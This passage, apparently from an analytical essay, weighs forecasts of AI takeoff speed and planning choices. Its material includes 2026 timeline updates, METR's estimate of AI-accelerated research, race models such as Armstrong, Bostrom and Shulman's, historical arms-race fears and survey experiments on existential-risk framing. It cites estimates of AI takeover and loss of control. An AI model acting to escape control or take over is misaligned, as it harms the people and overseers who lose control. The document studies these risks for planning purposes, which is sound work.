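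The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months at five months each, which gives May 2028. This date is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. A doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, gives November 2027. If uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, a doubling time of five months gives spring 2030.

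The project's full model can also use time horizons or company revenue to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and it then simulates how automation speeds up later research. Each author decides how much weight to give each method. Their forecasts have moved in both directions since they published *AI 2027*, a scenario somewhat faster than their median forecasts at the time.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
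|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Scenario: takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Medians for an automated coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | All authors: a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

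In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecast dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

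The November revision came mostly from METR's report. If AI is responsible for four fifths of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues infer. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three.

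They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the trend in self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. The full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November, and a later date if the histories must also match 1.2 in May. The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Applying the same four fifths to METR's figure for all developers would give an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3.

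All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a planner has to adjust them for the chance that someone does. Suppose AI that can automate all white-collar work has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development, and there is a 30% chance that governments or companies slow it enough to prevent this. The planner's figure should then be 70% of 50%, or 35%.

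### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano was for years among the best-known advocates of gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay, he expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On that view, people would live through several years of obviously rapid change before the most extreme change began.

In November 2026, Christiano gave a much more urgent forecast in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026). He sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That would be before the four-year doubling he had expected to come first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he puts the chance of an actual AI takeover in the next year lower, at about 10%. His three-year estimate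 is near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

Christiano's change of mind is some evidence, given his record, but it would be stronger evidence if he had reached it independently. He and the AI Futures Project both made their forecasts within two weeks of METR's report. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

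### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

Sceptics can accept that AI is speeding up research and still argue that diminishing returns mean the speedup may not last. Cotra's own model implies that a doubled pace does not sustain itself, because faster research uses up easy ideas faster while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. If models improved more slowly for a year, progress could drop back towards its old rate. METR saw no strong diminishing returns up to October 2026, but that covers only the first year of acceleration and is weak evidence about the fifth.

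Limits on computing power could also slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on tasks with a score. A company could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of the company's computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The limit is real, but the slowdown is not yet obvious, since METR's November update found continued exponential gains on checkable tasks. Despite predicting a slowdown, the post gives a median forecast of AGI within three years.

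Other sceptics expect some tasks to be hard to automate. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need data from law, medicine or factory work to become superhuman at those, and that data can be collected only as fast as real-world events produce it. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible and notes that METR's report is not evidence for or against it. Patel has long argued that models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

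Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think the situation is serious enough to need a proper plan, and neither thinks the difference between their probabilities is huge.

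### When research is automated, and how fast progress runs afterwards

Most of the new evidence concerns when AI will take over AI research, and little of it concerns how long takeoff will last after that.

The August update from Lifland and colleagues gives slightly earlier dates but a lower probability of very fast takeoff. The probability fell because they changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a new training run. Another of their November methods, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is the condition sceptics mostly dispute.

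Cotra's square-root relation gives some idea of what the condition requires. If automation made research labour a hundred times faster while the computing power for experiments stayed on trend, ten years of algorithmic improvements would fit into one, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If experiments matter more than labour, the same automation would speed up progress much less. Measurements at AI companies could narrow this down by showing how many experiments a typical improvement needs and how the gains change as labour speeds up. METR saw some evidence of this kind at Anthropic but could not publish it.

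AI that succeeds at AI research may also not succeed at everything else. If the sceptics are right that some tasks resist automation, AI could automate AI research suddenly and still take years to complete a takeoff. A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of sudden takeoff.

### A range with unreliable ends

Planners are no longer totally ignorant about takeoff speed. Erdil's 20% and the 65% at the top of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that can automate all white-collar work roughly show how much informed people disagree. Neither is exactly the figure needed for the payoff table, because both cover only the next few years, while a takeoff in the 2030s could also be sudden, and the AI Futures figure assumes no deliberate slowdown.

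Suppose the planner still uses a range of 20 to 65% for the probability of a sudden takeoff. A planner who maximises expected value would choose the gradual-takeoff plan at 20% and the mixed plan at 65%. One who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would also choose the mixed plan. At 65%, the mixed plan is worth about 44, compared with 38 for the gradual-takeoff plan and 37 for the sudden-takeoff plan. The sudden-takeoff plan is not the best choice at any probability in this range.

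This conclusion would change if the top of the range were 90%, because the sudden-takeoff plan would then be worth 32 and the mixed plan 30.5. Recent experience gives planners little reason to trust either end of the range. The AI Futures Project gave a chance of less than 4% to something that, three months later, it thought had happened. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either these forecasters were overconfident or METR's estimate is too high, and outsiders can't tell which while the evidence stays private. It would be sensible to use a wider range than the published forecasts suggest and check whether the same plan still comes out best. A range of 0 to 100%, however, would ignore the measurements, which show that research at one leading company has probably sped up and that people still do its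 most important work.

The forecasts also change what counts as a hedge. For someone who gives a sudden takeoff a 60% chance, it is the expected case, and the neglected possibility may be that AI research runs into one of the sceptics' obstacles and takeoff lasts fifteen years. In the logarithmic model, a planner with that forecast and 100 units of effort would still put 40 into the gradual case if nobody else were working on either case. Ord's wide spread of dates is a reason for similar caution. Effort for the gradual case should go first to work that latecomers can't speed up, such as training a generation of regulators or starting long treaty negotiations. A labour ministry that has never considered a six-month takeoff should hedge by preparing for one.

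## Race models and historical cases: can preparing for the worst bring it about?

A plan made for a sudden takeoff could make one more likely, because companies and governments decide how fast to build AI and watch one another's preparations. A planner who takes a probability from these forecasts and then picks a plan is treating that probability as if no plan could change it.

### When a warning works as an advertisement

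Cotton-Barratt and Ord raised the simplest version of this worry, about publicising AI that improves itself. They still thought the subject worth discussing, but asked researchers to take care not to promote the approach to people who might design such systems.

That advice mattered more when few people had heard of the idea, but AI companies no longer need safety researchers to tell them about it. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026 AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

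Governments may still be open to persuasion. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of all-powerful AI encourages nations to compete for it, which benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Chan and colleagues address their warning to heads of government, among others, so if it makes AI more appealing to anyone, it probably does so to governments.

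### The belief that a short race decides everything

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and links it to takeoff speed. If an AI needs only weeks or hours to become superintelligent, a country with a slight lead at the start could end up far ahead permanently. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the advantage depends on such a leap. If AI's military value grew gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep up. A government that expects a gradual takeoff therefore has much less reason to race.

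Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how these ideas reached American policy. After the release of ChatGPT, officials in the Biden administration began to worry that human-level AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to get it would keep its lead. They focused on slowing China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. In 2024 a congressional commission went further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

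There is little sign that China saw things the same way. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they invest a fraction of what American companies do. China also has fewer advanced chips, so its restraint may partly reflect limited resources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

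Supporters of racing usually have a *prisoner's dilemma* in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this overrates victory, because a rival could steal or sabotage the winner's AI and the winner could lose control of it. They propose these payoffs, in which only the order matters:

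| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Racing against a rival that holds back now gains nothing and loses nothing, so a country with even a slight suspicion that its rival will race should race too. Restraint becomes stable only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it is, and call this situation a *trust dilemma*. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3, a country should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race. Speeches and reports that raise that estimate from 40% to 60% in both countries could start a race that neither wanted.

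Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assess the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. These include developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together. CNAS (2019) argues that the real danger for each country is a perceived race in which everyone hurries to deploy unsafe systems, not the prospect of falling behind.

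American politicians and companies have used the race to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is about giving up rules at home for the sake of national security. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz's call to beat China by innovating instead of adopting "European-style regulations". In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

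It is less clear that worst-case planners are to blame. According to Transformer, several important officials in the Trump administration reject the idea that AGI is near. They still talked about a race but redefined winning as having the world run on American technology, and they continued to remove regulations. Belief in a sudden takeoff can strengthen the case for racing, but politicians evidently can support racing without it.

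### Secret projects

A government that expects a sudden takeoff may want to move the most advanced AI work into a guarded state facility. Its rivals could read this as a bid for dominance. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another feel less safe.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race could lead to war. If superintelligence could destroy a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, that country would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories of a rival close to building it. The rival could avoid this risk if no other country understood what superintelligence would mean, but the argument for racing assumes that states do understand. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Other countries might also hold off because they expected to win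 the race themselves, but then the race would be close and victory uncertain.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a large programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could misjudge who was ahead.

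Some strategists want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this works only if the states already believe such an attempt would be extremely dangerous or would give the winner a decisive advantage. Supporters of deterrence may therefore have to spread a belief that could also start a race.

Many preparations for a sudden takeoff carry little of this risk. A plan to cope with mass unemployment threatens nobody, and auditors inside AI companies could even reassure rivals. The danger comes mainly from projects that would look the same to a rival whether they were meant for defence or conquest. Secrecy may still be worthwhile despite this danger, because it can also prevent theft.

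### A model of a race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects caution. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

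A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. The two are equal when

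*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

and if this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

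More enmity always increases the danger. Adding teams does too, except that it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

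Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, a team that leads by *Δ* can maintain a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Above that level, the second team finds it worthwhile to reduce its own precautions and overtake. A close rival therefore forces the leader to drop nearly all its precautions. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but when enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

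In the model, a campaign that persuades two teams that they must not lose raises *e*. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. A government that starts its own project in response adds another team. The belief that a few weeks' lead will be decisive may also make shortcuts seem more valuable, which is like lowering *μ*.

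The model's finding that knowledge can make teams less careful may not count against the reporting requirements that Chan and colleagues recommend. Companies could report to auditors without telling their competitors, and a regulator, which the model doesn't include, could use the information to stop a reckless team. METR's published estimate of Anthropic's pace is closer to the kind of knowledge that makes teams less careful in the model.

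The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, so it can show what might follow from that belief but not whether the belief is true. It also doesn't represent takeoff. A race could make takeoff more dangerous without changing its speed, which would lower every figure in the payoff table. To argue that a race also makes takeoff more sudden, one must assume that competitors would be less willing to pause between generations of AI, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

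### When a plan changes the odds

Suppose a sudden takeoff has a 50% chance. The mixed plan then has an expected value of 52.5, against 50 for the gradual-takeoff plan. But the mixed plan includes some preparations that could alarm a rival. If adopting it raises the chance of a sudden takeoff to 60%, its expected value is

0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 80 = 47,

and the gradual-takeoff plan is better. The two are equal when the mixed plan raises the chance to about 54.5%, so the planner can accept an increase of about 4.5 percentage points.

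At a starting probability of 45%, an increase of 2.3 points is enough to remove the mixed plan's advantage, while at 65% it takes 11.4 points. Few planners could move the odds that far. A labour ministry certainly couldn't, and neither could most research groups. The American or Chinese government or a leading AI company might, so the objection applies mainly to them.

By the same arithmetic, each percentage-point reduction in the chance of a sudden takeoff adds 0.8 points to the expected value of the gradual-takeoff plan and 0.55 to that of the mixed plan. If an agreement between the leading companies reduced that chance from 50% to 40%, the mixed plan's expected value would rise from 52.5 to 58, even with no better preparation for either case.

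Maximin and minimax regret don't account for any of this, because neither uses the probability of a sudden takeoff. The mixed plan's worst outcome is 25 and its largest regret is 10 whether the plan leaves that probability at 50% or raises it to 99%.

A planner could try to account for this danger by adding a scenario in which takeoff is sudden only if someone prepares for it. The gradual-takeoff plan scores 90 in this scenario, because takeoff stays gradual, while the sudden-takeoff plan scores 30 and the mixed plan 25. The largest regrets are now 60 for the sudden-takeoff plan, 20 for the gradual-takeoff plan and 65 for the mixed plan, so minimax regret selects the gradual-takeoff plan. Maximin still selects the sudden-takeoff plan, whose worst outcome remains 30. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so the new scenario determines which plan the rule selects, however unlikely the scenario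 is.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule works better if each plan has its own range. With a range of 20 to 65%, the gradual-takeoff plan is worth 38 under the rule. The mixed plan still scores higher unless adopting it raises the top of its own range above about 76%.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb led many scientists to join the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that, unknown to them, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and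 materials for other weapons.

The scientists' fear of a German bomb sped up the development of nuclear weapons, but it did not cause Germany to build one. In that sense the race was mistaken, not self-fulfilling. It did help another dictatorship, the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949 and would have needed longer without secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. According to the Bulletin, the scientists were nevertheless right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. What happened later is harder to defend. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious programme, but his colleagues stayed.

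After the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American experts became convinced that it was far ahead and might soon be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. This supposed "missile gap" led them to push for a rapid build-up. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later wrote that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had disputed the gap, but their views were sidelined. According to the Bulletin, the build-up hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

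This case comes closer to a self-fulfilling fear, because the Soviet Union did build a large missile force later in the 1960s. But it had its own reasons for doing so, and it is hard to say how much of that force was a response to the American missile force.

People remember both cases because the fears were wrong. To judge how often such fears are wrong, we would also have to count the cases where a rival was ahead of expectations. The Soviet bomb was one, since it came several years before most American officials expected it.

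AI is also harder to monitor than bombs and missiles. The United States could eventually count Soviet missiles and correct its mistake, but no country can photograph a rival's algorithms. The Bulletin cites a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that countries can fake advances in AI fairly easily. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that treaties can count and cap, because it sees AI as a general-purpose capability for which countries compete through chips, factories and talent. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification, because they think a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe now that commercial companies are trying to build superintelligence themselves.

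Commercial competition is another difference between AI and the Manhattan Project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues in one passage that the real race to AGI is mostly between US companies. These companies would compete for customers and investors even if officials had never worried about China. Without the Manhattan Project, nobody would have built an atomic bomb in 1945.

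Finally, the makers of the atomic bomb could expect it to stay under human control. Rendall and colleagues regard losing control of AI as a kind of risk that past arms races did not have. If they are right, rushing is even less attractive than it was in 1942, because the country that wins could be the first to suffer.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also prevent what it predicts by prompting people to act. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and ask for a speed limit on AI progress, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow down if necessary. If governments adopted these measures, an intelligence explosion would become less likely, and the warning might later look exaggerated.

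The year-2000 computer problem is the usual example, though people still argue about it. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics note that countries such as Italy, which started late and did less, also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old systems and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

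Even if the repairs did prevent a disaster, they were easier to ask for than a slowdown in AI development. A bank benefited from repairing its computers whether or not other banks did the same, but an AI company that slows down may fall behind its competitors.

People worried about the same danger can also reach opposite conclusions. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race to stay ahead of China, partly so that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also worry about such an explosion, but want ways to slow it down. Planners can't control who reads their warnings, but they can reduce the risk of backfire by recommending measures that companies and countries can take without losing ground to their rivals.

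Planning for a gradual takeoff can change the odds too. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success in controlling AI would make governments and companies complacent. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which governments treat as if it could never fail because it has not failed so far. A government that expects takeoff to last decades may not bother to check how much AI research companies have automated, or to prepare a way to interrupt it.

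Suppose complacency under the gradual-takeoff plan raises the chance of a sudden takeoff from 50% to 55%. That plan's expected value then falls from 50 to 46, and the mixed plan remains better unless the mixed plan itself raises the chance of a sudden takeoff to nearly 62%. Planners who count only the side effects of preparing for the worst will therefore be biased against it. They need to estimate how each plan, including the one that looks harmless, would change the odds.

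### Would building AI sooner make takeoff more gradual?

In 2023, OpenAI hoped for short timelines and a slow takeoff, based on a related claim that starting early would help slow takeoff down. If that is true, planners who try to delay AI could cause the sudden takeoff they fear.

The main reason is *compute overhang*, a stock of chips that could run far more AI than anyone is currently running. If human-level AI arrives after a long ban on large training runs, the first company to resume can jump ahead by using all the better chips that have accumulated. Supporters also thought in 2023 that companies could coordinate more easily early on, while the leading ones were few, Western and mostly willing to acknowledge the risks.

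They added that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, partly because governments tend to regulate technologies they can already see. One rough guess from that year was that a six-month pause would shorten takeoff by three months, because hardware would keep improving meanwhile. On that guess, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

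Starting sooner does not necessarily make takeoff gradual, even though a gradual takeoff may well start sooner because AI becomes useful earlier. Companies have some control over when they build powerful AI, but perhaps much less over how quickly it then improves. If software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, a shortage of chips may not slow it much, and hurrying only leaves less time to prepare.

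Suppose, as in an example from the 2023 debate, that hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50% if overhangs largely determine takeoff speed, but lowers it from 1% to zero if the technology allows a fast takeoff anyway. If the two cases are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and waiting gives 3%. But these figures assume that waiting is nearly hopeless in both cases. Someone who thinks that extra years of safety research would give humanity a 60% chance of survival in the second case, and that hurrying would eliminate most of that chance, should prefer to wait.

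Events since 2023 have also weakened the argument. Early success attracted investors rather than using up a fixed supply of chips. American companies are now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, so there is far more hardware for automated researchers to use. Coordination has become harder too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Transformer reports that the release prompted fresh calls for deregulation.

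The overhang remains a good objection to a pause that stops training but lets chips pile up. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting chip production at the same time. Advanced chips depend on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, so a few governments acting together could slow production for everyone.

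## Survey experiments and field evidence: does worst-case focus distort priorities?

A focus on the worst case could also do harm without changing takeoff speed, by distorting people's priorities. Critics say that talk of catastrophe draws concern away from the harms AI already causes, that it takes resources from work that needs years to produce results, and that its advocates lose credibility when the feared date passes. The evidence is best on the first criticism, which researchers have tested in experiments.

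### Concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

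One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introductory text. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question combined two separate ones, so they later asked how likely each harm was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened.

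The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much those ratings changed.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
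|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the changes are increases, though only the 0.18 in the first study is statistically significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi preregistered. The fall of 0.42 points in the second study narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted *P* = 0.051). It disappeared in the larger sample of the third study, which was partly an attempt to replicate the first two. That is reassuring, although the design had also changed. Participants in the second study rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all the statements.

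*Nature*'s editors had urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Defenders of such talk welcomed the result, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats it as refuting the claim that doomsday talk distracts from present risks. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

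The caution is justified because participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas an editor has one front page, a legislature has limited sitting days and a doctoral student picks one thesis topic. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage, and these were about existential threats in general, not a sudden takeoff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. It contrasts the study with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

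Evidence about institutions is mostly anecdotal. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" the AI debate that September, after a security incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. By Sinha's count, this has happened about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. Britain's House of Lords, by contrast, considered the same fears and kept its priorities. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords called the fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from matters such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though the Lords would not rule out a catastrophe.

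Legislation would provide a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024. Researchers could sort such bills by subject and year to see whether bills on present harms became rarer when extinction risk was in the news.

Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to displace other priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think AI is more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. A government that wants public support for preparing for a sudden takeoff may therefore do better to talk about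 mass unemployment than about extinction.

### Work that takes years

A society that tried to prevent every conceivable catastrophe could run out of money for anything else. It is hard to tell whether something similar is happening within AI safety, because there are no good figures on how the field divides its money and staff between projects that should produce results within a year or two and projects that take a decade. It would be useful to classify each grant by how long the project should take to produce results, then compare the totals before and after forecasts moved earlier.

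Even a clear shift towards urgent work could be reasonable. If a funder comes to think that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving before a slow project produces its benefits, then by Ord's reasoning the project loses half its value to that funder, so cutting some slow projects is sensible. Funders distort priorities only if they cut slow work by more than their forecasts justify.

Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives an example of how short timelines can affect careers. He says many people in Silicon Valley expect AI to make their skills irrelevant within a few years, so they try to get rich quickly instead of learning. If AI turns out to amplify human work, they may have missed the best time in history to build skills. This observation is about one community, and he gives no figures to support it.

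Governments might underfund slow work even if nobody had ever warned of a sudden takeoff. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They want governments to invest in *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. That requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the American federal government does badly, whereas restricting a few AI companies can take as little as one executive order. They add that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

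Defenders of urgency also deny that it conflicts with slow work. *Radical Optionality* starts from a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and concludes that governments should build capacity now because doing so takes years. This is a good answer in principle, but it doesn't show what people who believe in short timelines fund in practice.

### How people received *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the obvious case for studying how a missed date affects credibility, but 2027 has not begun. The only evidence so far is how people reacted when its authors moved their forecasts later and then earlier again.

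In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had AGI arrive in the year they thought most likely. Their median dates were somewhat later, so by their own estimates AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. Readers could easily miss this, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's website to prevent misunderstandings.

The press and other critics often treated the scenario as a firm prediction. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) said it predicted AI agents better than people at virtually every task within two years, and added that bold claims are the best way to attract attention. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, listed it among works claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the scenario has two endings, one of which was written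 to show a more hopeful outcome.

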